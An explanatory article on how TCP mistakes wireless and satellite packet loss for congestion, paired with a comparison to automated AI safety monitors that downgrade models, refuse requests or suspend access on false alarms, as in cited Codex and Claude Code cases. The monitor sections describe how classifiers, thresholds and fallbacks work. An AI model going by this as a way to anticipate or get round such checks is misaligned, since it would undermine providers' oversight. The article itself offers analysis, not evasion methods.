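# Misread failure signals in TCP congestion control and automated AI safeguards

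## Background on TCP, AI monitors and automatic slowdowns

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) is the set of rules that most internet traffic follows between computers. Its congestion control sets how fast a computer may send data. When data goes missing, TCP treats the loss as a sign that too many computers are sending at once, and the sender slows down. Companies that offer AI models over the internet have also built automatic slowdowns. Software checks users' requests, and when one looks dangerous, the service blocks it, answers it with a weaker model or suspends access. Both systems act on an ambiguous sign before anyone knows what caused it, and sometimes the action is wrong.

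A large file can download slowly over a weak wireless link even when nobody else is using the link and it could carry far more data. Radio interference occasionally destroys a packet, and each time the server cuts its speed as though the link were full, which does nothing to reduce the interference.

In the AI case, a programmer's coding assistant suddenly gets worse. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user on the forum Hacker News described this happening one afternoon with OpenAI's assistant Codex. It became much slower and felt different, and its logs showed that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a mechanism that produces this effect. When traffic looks like a cyberattack, automated checks send it to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. *Fuck your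 AI safeguards* (2026), by techtipsy, describes a case that the author considered harmless. A product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the repair. On other occasions, the engineer writes, the assistant pointed to an older model instead.

### Packets, acknowledgements and the congestion window

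TCP splits a file into packets, usually of a little under 1,500 bytes each. When packets arrive, the receiver sends an acknowledgement, a short message marking the point up to which it has all the data. The time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement is the round-trip time, which might be a tenth of a second over a long distance.

A sender that waited for each acknowledgement before sending the next packet would be idle nearly all the time, so TCP lets it have many packets in transit at once. The congestion window is the sender's own limit on how much unacknowledged data it can have in the network. The receiver also sets a limit, and the smaller of the two applies, but the receiver's limit plays no part in what follows. Speed is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time, so shrinking the window slows the transfer in proportion. With 1,000-byte packets and a round trip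 of a tenth of a second, a window of 40 packets gives 3.2 megabits per second, and a window of one packet gives 80 kilobits per second.

TCP also uses acknowledgements to pace its sending. Van Jacobson, the network engineer who designed most of these rules with Mike Karels, explained the idea in a mailing list message, *Dynamic Congestion Avoidance / Control (long message)* (Jacobson, 1988). Once a connection is running steadily, a new packet should enter the network only when an old one has left it. Acknowledgements come back no faster than the slowest link on the path delivers packets, so a sender that releases one packet per acknowledgement automatically matches that link's speed. Jacobson called this "self clocking". A sender can't pace itself this way at the start, because it has nothing in the network and so no acknowledgements to go by.

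### One connection, step by step

*TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) sets out the standard rules. The table applies them to an invented connection with 1,000-byte packets and a receiver that acknowledges every packet. Besides the window, the sender keeps a slow start threshold, the window size at which growth changes from fast to cautious. The standard recommends setting this threshold arbitrarily high at first, so a real connection's initial fast growth usually continues until something goes wrong. In the table, the threshold starts at 32 packets so that both kinds of growth appear.

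| Stage | Congestion window (packets) | Slow start threshold (packets) |
|---|---|---|
| The connection opens | 4 | 32 |
| Slow start, three round trips | 8, 16, 32 | 32 |
| Congestion avoidance, eight round trips | 33, 34 and so on to 40 | 32 |
| Three duplicate acknowledgements arrive | 20 | 20 |
| Congestion avoidance, ten round trips | 21, 22 and so on to 30 | 20 |
| The retransmission timeout expires | 1 | 15 |
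| Slow start, four round trips | 2, 4, 8, 15 | 15 |
| Congestion avoidance | 16, 17 and onwards | 15 |

In slow start, every acknowledgement of new data increases the window by one packet. A window of four packets brings four acknowledgements and grows to eight, so the window doubles with each round trip. Despite its name, slow start is the fastest growth phase in the scheme. It is slow only compared with the older practice of sending a full window at once.

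At the threshold, the sender switches to congestion avoidance and adds about one packet per round trip. It keeps increasing the amount it sends because it receives no signal when capacity is available. If another transfer on the same path finishes, the sender can discover the freed capacity only by sending a little more and seeing whether the packets get through.

Then one packet is lost while 40 are in transit. The packets behind it still arrive, but the receiver cannot confirm anything past the gap, so it responds to each one by repeating its last acknowledgement. These repeats are called duplicate acknowledgements. After the third, the sender immediately resends the missing packet and halves its window from 40 packets to 20. (The window is briefly 23, to allow for the three packets that have evidently reached the receiver.) The sender does not use slow start because, as Allman and colleagues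 explain, each duplicate shows that a packet has left the network, so acknowledgements are still arriving and can pace the sending.

The later loss, at a window of 30, is worse because no acknowledgements come back, as would happen if a short radio outage lost a whole window of packets. The sender can only wait for its retransmission timeout, which it calculates from the round-trip times it has measured. When the timeout expires, the sender sets the threshold to 15 packets, half the data that was under way, resets the window to one packet, and begins slow start again. Getting back to 30 packets takes 19 round trips. If duplicate acknowledgements had revealed the same loss, the window would have dropped to 15 and recovered in 15 round trips. The timeout therefore adds the wait itself and four round trips in which the connection carries very little data.

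Textbooks still teach these classic rules, known as Reno, but most computers now run a successor called CUBIC. Linux, Windows and Apple systems all use it by default, according to *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* by Xu, Ha and colleagues. After duplicate acknowledgements, CUBIC keeps 70% of the window where Reno keeps half, so the window in the example would shrink from 40 packets to 28 instead of 20. CUBIC also recovers its earlier window size sooner on long, fast paths. A timeout still cuts the window to one packet, and a missing packet triggers a slowdown under both sets of rules.

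### The collapse of October 1986

TCP did not always behave like this. In October 1986, throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) counts this as the first of a series of "congestion collapses" and describes how he and Karels looked for the cause.

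Premature retransmission caused a large part of the congestion. As a network fills, packets wait longer in queues, and their waiting times vary more. By Jacobson's estimate, round-trip times vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity. The timers suggested in the TCP specification could handle loads of at most 30%. Above that level, senders retransmitted packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies joined the same queue, which increased delays and caused more timers to expire, so the network used its capacity to carry duplicates.

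Jacobson's measurements show how much the new rules changed. One connection without slow start used 35% of the available capacity and sent some of its data five times. With slow start, the same machines on the same path wasted no capacity on retransmissions. A second test ran four simultaneous transfers over a shared link with a 50-packet queue. About 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent without congestion avoidance were retransmissions, compared with 89 of 8,281 with it. Jacobson acknowledges choosing test conditions that would provoke congestion, but notes that ordinary use of the network at the time came close to them. The results are good evidence that senders must back off when queues overflow. They do not cover packets lost for other reasons, which Jacobson set aside as rare on the paths of the day.

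### What slow start does and does not assume

TCP responds to packet loss by halving the window or resetting it to one packet, and this response rests on the assumption that loss means congestion. Descriptions of TCP's trouble with wireless links often wrongly attribute that assumption to slow start, probably because a reset leads back into slow start. Slow start is a rule for enlarging the window when the sender has no recent acknowledgements to go by, and every new connection uses it before any packet has been lost.

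Jacobson already complained in 1988 that people confused slow start with congestion avoidance, though the two had "completely different objectives". His own wording may have added to the confusion, since his short statement of slow start includes the instruction to drop to one packet after a loss.

Repairing a download slowed by misread losses requires changing TCP's decision to cut its window. A gentler or faster slow start would not help a connection that keeps halving its window on duplicate acknowledgements, because that connection never enters slow start. After a timeout, there is a case for slow start even when interference caused the loss, because the acknowledgements have stopped and the sender has to get them flowing again.

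### Monitors, alarms and throttles

An AI monitor is an automated system that scores requests, outputs or actions for danger. It is often a classifier, a model trained to sort material into categories such as "harmless" and "attack". An alarm is a score that crosses the threshold the provider has set for taking action. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so material that the user never typed can trigger them. An alarm on a harmless request can also be intentional. In its account of its biology classifier, Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks as a precaution even though they are very likely benign.

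A throttle is an automatic response that reduces what a user, or an AI agent working for a user, can do. The mildest common form is the fallback, in which the service passes the flagged request to a less capable model. Codex and Claude Fable both do this, and in Anthropic's apps the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Other throttles refuse the request outright. Stronger ones affect more than the flagged request. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to a model after enough suspicious activity, and the whole organisation may lose access if the customer has not given its end users separate identifiers. Providers use all these throttles to prevent misuse, which is the use of an AI system to cause harm that the provider prohibits. This is difficult because many requests are dual-use. For example, a question about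 how an attack works could come from an attacker or from someone who has to stop one.

### Signal, cause and response

A signal is an event that a system can observe. For a TCP sender, it is the third duplicate acknowledgement or an expired timer, and for an AI service, it is an alarm. A cause is whatever produced the signal, and the system does not observe the cause.

The same signal can have several causes. Allman and colleagues note that duplicate acknowledgements can result from a dropped packet, packets arriving out of order, or the network copying a packet. A dropped packet may have met a full queue, which is a congestion loss, or it may have been lost to something else, such as radio interference or a change of base station, which is a random loss. The two can look identical to the sender. An alarm at an AI service is ambiguous in the same way. It may have been triggered by an attacker,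 an engineer repairing a product, or an alarming passage in a file the model opened.

A system's response to a signal may suit some of the possible causes and not others. When a TCP sender receives three duplicate acknowledgements, it resends the missing packet, which repairs the gap whatever caused it. It also cuts its window, which helps only against congestion, because a queue drains when fewer packets arrive. After a random loss there may be no queue to drain, and the sender then slows down without any benefit. Similarly, a fallback makes sense if the user intends harm, because it withholds the stronger model's help. If the user is the engineer with the one-line fix, the fallback prevents no harm and leaves the flaw open for longer.

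Such a response can still be a good rule, depending on how often the signal has the cause that the response suits and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example above, one needless halving leaves a connection below its former speed for 20 round trips, or two seconds. In 1986, senders that failed to slow down helped cut the network's throughput by a factor of 800 for everyone who shared the path.

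## Why one wireless loss can slow a connection on an idle link

### The 1988 argument from loss to congestion

Jacobson and Karels had good reasons, on the networks of 1988, to treat a missing packet as a sign of a full queue. A sender whose timer is too short treats slow packets as lost, as happened in 1986. Once the timer allows for how much round-trip times vary, Jacobson writes, a timeout indicates a lost packet "with some confidence". He considers two causes of loss, damage in transit and a queue with no room left. On most paths damage destroyed far fewer than 1% of packets, so a loss probably meant congestion.

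The chance that a lost packet signals congestion depends on how often queues overflow, and in 1988 they overflowed often. Jacobson mentions gateways, the routers of the day, that commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets for lack of buffer space. Even if damage had destroyed another 1%, a sender that treated every loss as congestion would have been right about 91% of the time. If full queues instead drop one packet in a thousand and interference destroys one in a hundred, the same rule is right about 9% of the time, and on an idle link, where no queue overflows, it is never right.

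The rule was also easy to introduce. Every network already dropped packets when its queues were full, so senders could use that signal immediately. Jacobson and Karels knew of a rival scheme in which the network signaled congestion explicitly, but it required a new bit in the packet headers and changes to every gateway.

### How much damage the scheme could tolerate

In a footnote to the August 1988 version of the paper, Jacobson estimated that the scheme could tolerate losing about one packet per window to damage, or 12–15% for the eight-packet window of a typical path on the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor. The November revision lowered the estimate to about 5%.

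The revised figure comes from how long a window takes to recover. After a cut from W packets, the sender transmits roughly W²/3 packets before the window is back at W. If packets are damaged less often than that, the window recovers fully before each loss, and the cuts slow the connection only slightly. For a window of eight packets, W²/3 is about 21 packets, or a loss rate of about 5%.

At that rate, the connection would already have been slow, because any protocol with a limited window stalls while it repairs a gap. Jacobson estimates that a loss rate p reduces throughput to 1/(1 + 2pW) of its normal value, where W is the window size in packets. With an eight-packet window, losing 1% of packets to damage reduces throughput by 14%, and losing 5% reduces it by 44%. Needless window cuts reduced it only slightly further.

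Jacobson's argument is weakest for large windows, because sensitivity to damage grows with the square of the window. Jacobson was concerned about this, but expected at least another generation of network evolution to pass before windows were large enough for it to matter, as they now are. A path that carries 100 megabits per second with a round trip of 100 milliseconds needs about 856 packets of 1,460 bytes in transit. With that window, a sender transmits W²/3, or about 244,000, packets while recovering from one cut, compared with 21 in Jacobson's example. Damage to one packet in 10,000, a hundredth of the 1% that the 1988 argument used as its measure of "rare", would occur about 24 times during that recovery.

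The premise that damage is rare would therefore have come under strain even if everyone had stayed on cables. Radio made it fail outright.

### What happens to packets on a radio link

Noise and interference flip bits. The receiving hardware detects the error and discards the packet, so TCP detects only a missing packet. Even a low error rate can do harm, because a packet contains many bits. If one bit in a million arrives wrong and nothing corrects it, about 1.2% of 1,500-byte packets are damaged. *Challenges to Reliable Data Transport over Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (Balakrishnan, 1998) says that TCP performs poorly over wireless partly because these losses are more common than congestion losses, and attributes the harm from bit errors mainly to TCP misinterpreting them as congestion.

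In a fade, the signal weakens for a while, for example because something blocks it or reflections cancel it out. In *Improving Performance of TCP over Wireless Networks*, Bakshi, Krishna and colleagues simulated a link that alternated between a good signal, with one wrong bit in a million, and a deep fade, with one in a hundred. At the fade's error rate, practically no full-sized packet survives without error correction.

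A handoff is a change of base station or satellite. Packets already on their way to the old one may be lost or delayed while the network learns the device's new location. TCP responds to all losses with congestion control (Balakrishnan, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 1997, *A Comparison of Mechanisms for Improving TCP Performance over Wireless Links*).

How much the connection slows depends on the pattern of losses. Scattered bit errors mostly make TCP halve its window repeatedly, while a fade or handoff that drops a whole window of packets leads to a timeout.

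### The speed limit set by scattered losses

*The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm* (Mathis, Semke and colleagues, 1997) derives a short formula for how much scattered losses slow a connection. The paper assumes that the path is so lightly loaded that no queue ever forms, that it loses one packet in every 1/p at regular intervals, and that the sender follows the classic Reno rules.

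The window then moves in a sawtooth. It climbs to W packets, a loss halves it to W/2, and it grows by one packet per round trip until it reaches W again. The climb takes W/2 round trips. During the climb the window averages three quarters of W, so the sender transmits ¾W × W/2 = ⅜W² packets. One loss ends each climb, so this number must equal 1/p, which gives

W = √(8 / 3p)

Dividing the data sent in one climb by the time it takes gives the throughput:

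throughput ≈ (segment size / round-trip time) × 1.22 / √p

The segment size is the amount of data in a packet, and 1.22 is the square root of 3/2.

With 1,460-byte segments and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the first factor is 117 kilobits per second. At 1% loss the second factor is 12.2, so the connection averages about 1.4 megabits per second, and its window swings between about 8 and 16 packets. The formula doesn't include the link's capacity, so a 10-megabit link and a 1-gigabit link with this loss rate and round trip both deliver 1.4 megabits per second. To average 100 megabits per second, the connection can lose no more than about one packet in 490,000, or one every 57 seconds.

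The round-trip time matters as much as the segment size. The same 1% loss permits 14 megabits per second when the server is 10 milliseconds away. A poor radio link can therefore seem adequate for downloads from a nearby server and very slow for downloads from another continent.

The formula also holds when congestion causes the losses, but then the sender influences p. When the sender slows down, the queue drains and fewer packets are lost, so the connection settles at a rate the path can carry. With random loss, slowing down leaves p unchanged, and the connection settles at a speed unrelated to the path's capacity.

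Mathis and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with loss rates from 0.003% to 30%. They made the simulated link more than ten times faster than the connection needed and confirmed that no queue built up, so every cut in these runs was a mistaken response to loss without congestion. Below 1% loss, the predictions fitted well. At 10%, timeouts significantly affected the connection's behaviour, and the formula leaves them out, so it is best read as an upper limit. The constant also depends on the receiver. If the receiver acknowledges only every second packet, the constant falls from 1.22 to 0.87, and the speed in the 1% example falls to about 1 megabit per second.

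The slowdown also depends on how the losses are spaced. TCP versions with selective acknowledgements, which show the sender exactly which packets arrived, treat all losses within one round trip as a single congestion signal. The sender therefore halves its congestion window once if ten packets are lost in the same round trip, but may halve it ten times if the losses are spread over ten round trips.

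Lakshman and Madhow (1997), in *The Performance of TCP/IP for Networks with High Bandwidth-Delay Products*, derived the same square law by a different method. They modelled a single bottleneck link with a limited buffer, where each packet had a fixed probability of being lost after it passed through the queue. In their model, throughput depends on the loss probability multiplied by the square of the bandwidth-delay product, which is the number of packets the path holds when full. Throughput suffers significantly once the result of this multiplication exceeds about one, and badly at ten or more. For the 100-megabit example above, with one loss in 490,000 packets, the result is 1.5.

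In one of Lakshman and Madhow's simulations, the path held about 100 packets and lost one in a thousand, so the loss rate times the square of the path's capacity was about ten. After each cut, the sender restarted its cautious growth from a window far smaller than the 91 packets it would have restarted from without random loss. The buffer never overflowed in the period shown, and every loss was random. Lakshman and Madhow use "random loss" to include brief overflows caused by bursts of voice and video traffic, as well as radio errors. Their result therefore applies to any loss that the sender's own rate did not cause.

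### What CUBIC changes

CUBIC cuts the window less than Reno does and also regrows it differently. Under Xu and colleagues' rules, the window follows a cubic curve in elapsed time. It rises quickly after the cut, levels off near the size at which the loss occurred, and then rises faster again if there is no further loss. The time to regain a window of W packets is the cube root of 0.75W, in seconds.

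CUBIC's curve recovers from a loss much faster than Reno when the window is large. A Reno sender that averages 100 megabits per second in the example peaks at about 1,140 packets and needs 57 seconds to return to that peak after a loss, while CUBIC needs 9.5 seconds. When the window is small, the curve is slower than Reno. From a peak of 40 packets, CUBIC's curve would take 3.1 seconds, and Reno takes two.

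CUBIC's designers wanted it to perform at least as well as Reno, so it also calculates the window that a Reno-like rule would allow and uses that window whenever it is larger than CUBIC's own. After a cut to 70%, this rule adds about half a packet per round trip, which gives the same average speed as Reno.

The figures in the table come from the formula of Mathis and colleagues and the corresponding average for CUBIC, with 1,460-byte segments, a 100-millisecond round trip and spare capacity on the link.

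| Random loss | Reno (Mbit/s) | CUBIC (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45 | 123 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 143 | 692 |

CUBIC can fill 100 megabits per second with one loss in about 76,000 packets, while Reno can do so only if losses are as rare as one in 490,000. But CUBIC has no advantage at the loss rates of a bad radio link. For this round trip, it outperforms Reno only when losses are rarer than about one in 1,800 packets. That threshold changes sharply with distance, and for a 20-millisecond round trip it is about one in 230,000. A user on faulty Wi-Fi who downloads from a nearby server therefore gets, in effect, the response to loss that Jacobson and Karels designed.

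### Why a timeout costs more

After a timeout, the sender doubles its timer, and it doubles the timer again each time a retransmission goes unanswered. Jacobson argues that only this kind of exponential backoff has any hope of working when a sender doesn't know the network's layout or how many others are using it. On a congested network, retrying at fixed intervals can keep the queues full indefinitely. But after a radio outage, backoff leaves the sender silent on a working link because it receives no signal that the link has recovered.

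Suppose the retransmission timer is set to one second, and a handoff cuts the link just after the sender transmits a full window. The sender retries 1, 3 and 7 seconds after that transmission.

| Link is down for | Retries lost | Successful retry at | Silence after the link returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| 1.1 s | 1 | 3 s | 1.9 s |
| 3.1 s | 2 | 7 s | 3.9 s |

In the last two rows, the sender wastes more time after the outage than during it. It then needs another 25 round trips to rebuild its window from one packet to 40, which takes 2.5 seconds at 100 milliseconds per round trip.

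In the simulation by Bakshi and colleagues, a fade lasted from second 24 to second 28, and packets 44 to 50 were lost. The acknowledgements were lost too, so the sender did not detect the loss until its timer expired at 25.9 seconds. It resent packet 44 during the fade, lost it again, and resent it at 28.3 seconds, which happened to be only 0.3 seconds after the link recovered. If the fade had ended at 26 seconds, the sender would still have waited until 28.3 seconds, leaving a working link idle for 2.3 seconds.

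Measurements on an early wireless test network showed the same stalls. Each move between radio cells stopped a TCP connection for 800 milliseconds or longer, though people find pauses of around 200 milliseconds much easier to tolerate. When the sender resent the missing data as soon as the move was complete, without waiting for its timer, the pauses fell to roughly 200 milliseconds, so most of the original pause came from waiting for the timer. Timers were coarse at the time, typically multiples of 500 milliseconds according to Lakshman and Madhow. Finer timers shorten the first wait, but the wait still doubles after each successive timeout.

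Handoffs can also violate the first premise of the 1988 argument, that a timeout means a lost packet. When a device moves from a fast network to a slow one, its acknowledgements may take longer to return than the sender's timer allows. The timer then expires even though no packet was lost, and the sender retransmits data unnecessarily over the slower link.

Small windows make timeouts more likely, even without an outage. With fewer than four packets in transit, a loss cannot produce the three duplicate acknowledgements the sender needs to detect it quickly. Balakrishnan found that small windows caused a large number of timeouts, including in traffic from the web server of the Atlanta Olympic Games. Random loss shrinks the window, and once the window is small enough, the next loss causes a timeout instead of a halving.

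### What causes loss on satellite links

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is unusually well suited to studying handoffs because researchers can match delays and losses to a known schedule. It reassigns the links between user terminals and satellites every 15 seconds, at seconds 12, 27, 42 and 57 of each minute, everywhere in the world at once, according to *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (Zhao, Baude and colleagues, 2026).

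Most of these changes are brief. *Media-over-Multipath-QUIC for Realtime Video Applications* (2026) reports 103 reconfigurations lasting 22 to 172 milliseconds, with a median of 58, during 30 minutes of probing at one packet per millisecond. At 100 megabits per second, a sender transmits about 500 full-sized packets in 58 milliseconds. An interruption of that length is usually too short to trigger a timeout by itself, but it can destroy a burst of packets and cause the sender to cut its congestion window.

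Not every handoff loses packets. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which round-trip times generally stayed below 50 milliseconds, with spikes of up to 140 milliseconds about every 13 seconds and only occasional packet drops. It attributes the spikes to handoffs between beams or satellites. Their regular timing supports that explanation but does not prove it.

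An intervention provides stronger evidence than timing alone. *Dynamic Pacing for Real-time Satellite Traffic* (2025) describes video calls between a laptop on a Starlink terminal in Texas and a server in Utah. The sender held packets back in a larger queue to absorb the disturbance around handoffs, and mean packet loss was 40% lower than with the standard settings. This was probably because fewer packets were in flight while routes and satellite buffers were unsettled, although the experiment did not observe that directly. If so, handoffs caused a large share of the loss on this link.

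Movement adds losses at irregular times. Zhao and colleagues drove about 500 kilometres through the midwestern United States with a terminal on the roof of a vehicle. Bridges, road signs and trees repeatedly blocked the terminal's view of the satellite, and it tried others, sometimes several times within one 15-second slot. Searching for a new link accounted for up to 45% of total outage time. The throughput tests used a protocol without TCP's congestion control, so the interruptions they recorded came from the link and not from a sender slowing itself down.

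Some losses are hard to classify as either radio trouble or congestion. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) attributes Starlink outages primarily to handoffs, but finds the outages most frequent at 20:00, during the evening peak in internet use. Its explanation is that busy satellites must manage more handoffs with a limited number of antennas, so more handoffs fail. Too many users can therefore cause an outage by making a handoff fail. One sender cutting its window would do little to repair the handoff, though having fewer active users might have prevented the failure.

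A handoff can also lead to ordinary congestion. *Trace-driven Path Emulation of Satellite Networks using Hypatia* (2025) simulated a connection between Boston and Paris over Kuiper, Amazon's satellite network, with settings chosen so that the path could get through each reconfiguration without losing packets. CUBIC could still overfill the queue at the satellite link during a reconfiguration, which caused drops and a window cut, and slowing down was the correct response. A loss near a handoff is therefore more likely to have a radio cause, but it may still be due to congestion.

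De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua (2026), in *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet*, compared nine congestion control algorithms on real transfers. In April 2026 they connected a Starlink terminal in Melbourne to servers in six cities on five continents, with ten five-minute runs for each combination. When a single connection had the terminal to itself, BBRv3, which estimates the path's capacity instead of relying on loss, reached median download speeds of 134 to 248 megabits per second. CUBIC was substantially slower in most cities.

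One window cut per 15-second handoff is too little to explain a large shortfall in CUBIC's speed on most paths. If each scheduled handoff caused exactly one cut and nothing else went wrong, a Reno connection with a 100-millisecond round trip would average about 26 megabits per second. CUBIC, which grows its window faster, would average about 490 if the link could carry it, and about 160 with a 300-millisecond round trip. CUBIC was therefore probably reacting to additional losses or suffering timeouts. De Silva and colleagues include limited capacity, weather, handoffs and failed links between satellites in their mathematical model of loss, but their speed tests do not show how many of CUBIC's cuts each cause produced. The path may also be busy when the terminal has only one connection, because other customers share the satellite.

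### How much radio loss TCP still sees

A 1% error rate on the radio link no longer necessarily causes 1% loss for TCP, because Wi-Fi and mobile networks resend damaged data across that link themselves, usually before the distant sender could detect a gap. The formula applies only to the losses that this resending doesn't repair, so a modern phone in a room with radio interference can download far faster than the 1.4 megabits per second in the worked example.

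*Media-over-Multipath-QUIC for Realtime Video Applications* also compares algorithms on Wi-Fi, where video needed a median playback buffer of 411 milliseconds with CUBIC and 339 with the best algorithm tested. On Starlink, the figures were 475 and 368. The gap was smaller on Wi-Fi, as one would expect if local repair hides most of the radio loss, but this is a rough measure because CUBIC also adds delay by filling queues.

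Local repair takes time, and the sender's timer can expire before the repair finishes. When Bakshi and colleagues let the simulated base station resend lost data up to 13 times, the original sender no longer had to retransmit anything because of the fade between seconds 24 and 28. In the fade between seconds 10 and 14, however, the sender's timer expired at 13.75 seconds, while the base station was still trying to deliver packet 27. The sender then transmitted a second copy of the packet and began to slow down.

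## How TCP can find out why a packet was lost

In Bakshi and colleagues' simulation, the base station tried to repair the loss itself. When the repair finishes in time, the sender has no loss to misread. There are three other ways to avoid the mistake. The network can signal the cause of the loss to the sender, the sender can infer the cause from delays, or it can slow down at once and reverse the slowdown if later evidence shows it was unnecessary.

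### Repairing the loss before the sender notices

In the simplest kind of repair, the radio link resends every damaged packet, whatever it contains. Even a quick repair can cause the sender to slow down if packets arrive out of order. Suppose packet 5 is damaged. While the base station resends it, packets 6, 7 and 8 reach the receiver, which answers each with a duplicate acknowledgement. The third duplicate makes the sender resend packet 5 and halve its window, although the base station's copy may already have arrived. On their test network, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this response to duplicates did more harm than timers expiring during the repair.

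A link can avoid the problem by holding back later packets until the missing one arrives, but this adds delay. After detecting reordering on a path, some newer senders wait a fraction of a round trip for a late packet before treating it as lost.

The Berkeley group's own solution, the Snoop protocol, runs a TCP-aware program called the Snoop agent on the base station. The agent keeps a copy of each packet sent to the mobile device until the device acknowledges it. When a duplicate acknowledgement comes back, the agent checks whether it has a copy of the missing packet. If it does, the packet reached the base station, so the agent resends its copy and discards the duplicate acknowledgements before they reach the sender. If it doesn't, the packet was lost earlier, probably in a full queue, and the agent passes the duplicates on so that the sender slows down.

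The agent can separate the two cases because it can detect where the packet was lost, which the sender cannot. In Balakrishnan's experiments, about 12 kilobytes of memory per connection was enough for nearly the full benefit. If the agent loses its copies, the connection continues as ordinary TCP. But the acknowledgements have to return through the same base station, and the agent has to read TCP's headers, which encryption below TCP hides. QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of today's web traffic, encrypts its acknowledgements, so a Snoop agent could not read them.

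In a split connection, the sender's TCP connection stops at the base station, which opens a second one to the device, so the sender deals only with the wired part of the path. The sender can therefore receive an acknowledgement before the data has reached the device. If the base station then fails, the sender wrongly treats the data as delivered. Handoffs also become slower, because the old base station must pass the state of both connections to the new one. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite delays of hundreds of milliseconds for one such system, compared with 10 to 30 milliseconds for fast handoffs that don't split the connection.

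### Telling the sender that the radio link lost the packet

When the mobile device is the sender, the base station has no copy of a packet lost on the way to it. It can still tell the device about the loss through explicit loss notification. The base station records gaps in the sequence of packets it receives. When a duplicate acknowledgement comes back for a packet in one of those gaps, the base station sets a bit in the acknowledgement. The device then resends the packet without cutting its window.

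The method also works for a radio link in the middle of a path. Suppose data crosses the link from station A to station B. B sets the bit for any packet it never received. A clears the bit if it never received the packet either, because the loss then happened before the radio link. The sender sees the bit set only if the packet was lost between A and B.

Notification is harder when the device is receiving. Its hardware may detect a damaged packet, but the header that identifies the connection may be damaged too, or the packet may never arrive. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest protecting the header with an error-correcting code, or having the base station send the notification when it sees duplicate acknowledgements.

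Balakrishnan tested notification on uploads from a mobile device, over a path between Berkeley and an IBM laboratory in New York with one radio link and 16 internet hops. Notification roughly doubled Reno's throughput at medium to high error rates, but made less difference at low error rates because Reno already performed well.

### The Berkeley comparison

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared these approaches on one network and published the first results in 1996 and a longer account in 1997. A PC sent 8-megabyte files to a base station, which forwarded them to a laptop over WaveLAN, an early wireless network with a raw speed of 2 megabits per second. The PC and the base station were joined by a 10-megabit Ethernet cable in the local tests and separated by 16 internet hops in the wide-area tests. Without radio errors, TCP reached 1.5 megabits per second in the local tests and 1.35 in the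 wide-area tests.

The group generated the radio errors artificially, at random intervals averaging one error per 64 kilobytes. These errors destroyed about 2.3% of the 1,400-byte data packets and also affected acknowledgements. The group ran the wide-area tests at night and checked that congestion caused none of the losses. The results in the table are for a 32-kilobyte buffer.

| Scheme | Local (Mbit/s) | Wide area (Mbit/s) |
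|---|---|---|
| *Changes to the sender and receiver* | | |
| Reno | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| NewReno | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Standard selective acknowledgements | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| SMART selective acknowledgements | 1.25 | not tested |
| Explicit loss notification | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Loss notification, resending after one duplicate | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| *Repair by the base station* | | |
| Plain local resending | 1.20 | 0.82 |
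| Local resending with SMART | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Snoop | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| Snoop with SMART | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| *Split connection* | | |
| Reno on the radio link | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SMART on the radio link | 1.30 | 1.10 |

NewReno is a version of Reno that can repair several losses in one window without waiting for a timeout, repairing one per round trip. SMART is a simple form of selective acknowledgement that immediately treats any gap as a loss. That is safe only where packets stay in order, as they do across a single radio link.

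Snoop with SMART came within 10% of the error-free speed on both networks. Making local resending TCP-aware, as Snoop does, helped most on the wide-area network, where it raised throughput by 45% over plain local resending, compared with 13% on the local network. With plain resending, the sender and the base station both retransmitted about 90% of the lost packets, and the sender kept cutting its window. Even a reduced window could fill the local path, which held less than two packets, but the window often fell below the 16 or so packets needed to fill the wide-area path.

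Good performance did not require splitting the connection. When the connection was split and the radio link used Reno, the connection over that link kept timing out, the base station's 64-kilobyte buffer filled up, and the original sender had to stop. In the local tests, this split was no faster than ordinary Reno. Over the wide-area network, it nearly doubled Reno's throughput because the original sender saw no losses and kept a large window, but every other scheme was faster. With SMART on the radio link, the split connection did well on both networks, mostly because SMART recovered from losses better there, but Snoop with SMART did better without a split.

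Balakrishnan and colleagues report that loss notification more than doubled Reno's throughput over the wide-area network but raised it by only a third on the local one. Standard selective acknowledgements did better than notification on both networks, even though the sender still treated every loss as congestion. At this error rate, avoiding timeouts therefore helped more than knowing why a packet was lost. The notification scheme still suffered some timeouts because it could not report several losses in one window, and the group expected it to do well when combined with selective acknowledgements.

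The advantage of the best schemes depended on the error rate. In local tests with one error per 128 or 256 kilobytes, the improved schemes performed similarly. With one error per 16 kilobytes, the two Snoop variants were about nine times as fast as Reno. Selective acknowledgements helped when errors came in bursts. When each error destroyed six packets in a row, Snoop alone reached 0.84 megabits per second, while Snoop with SMART, which uses selective acknowledgements, reached 1.10.

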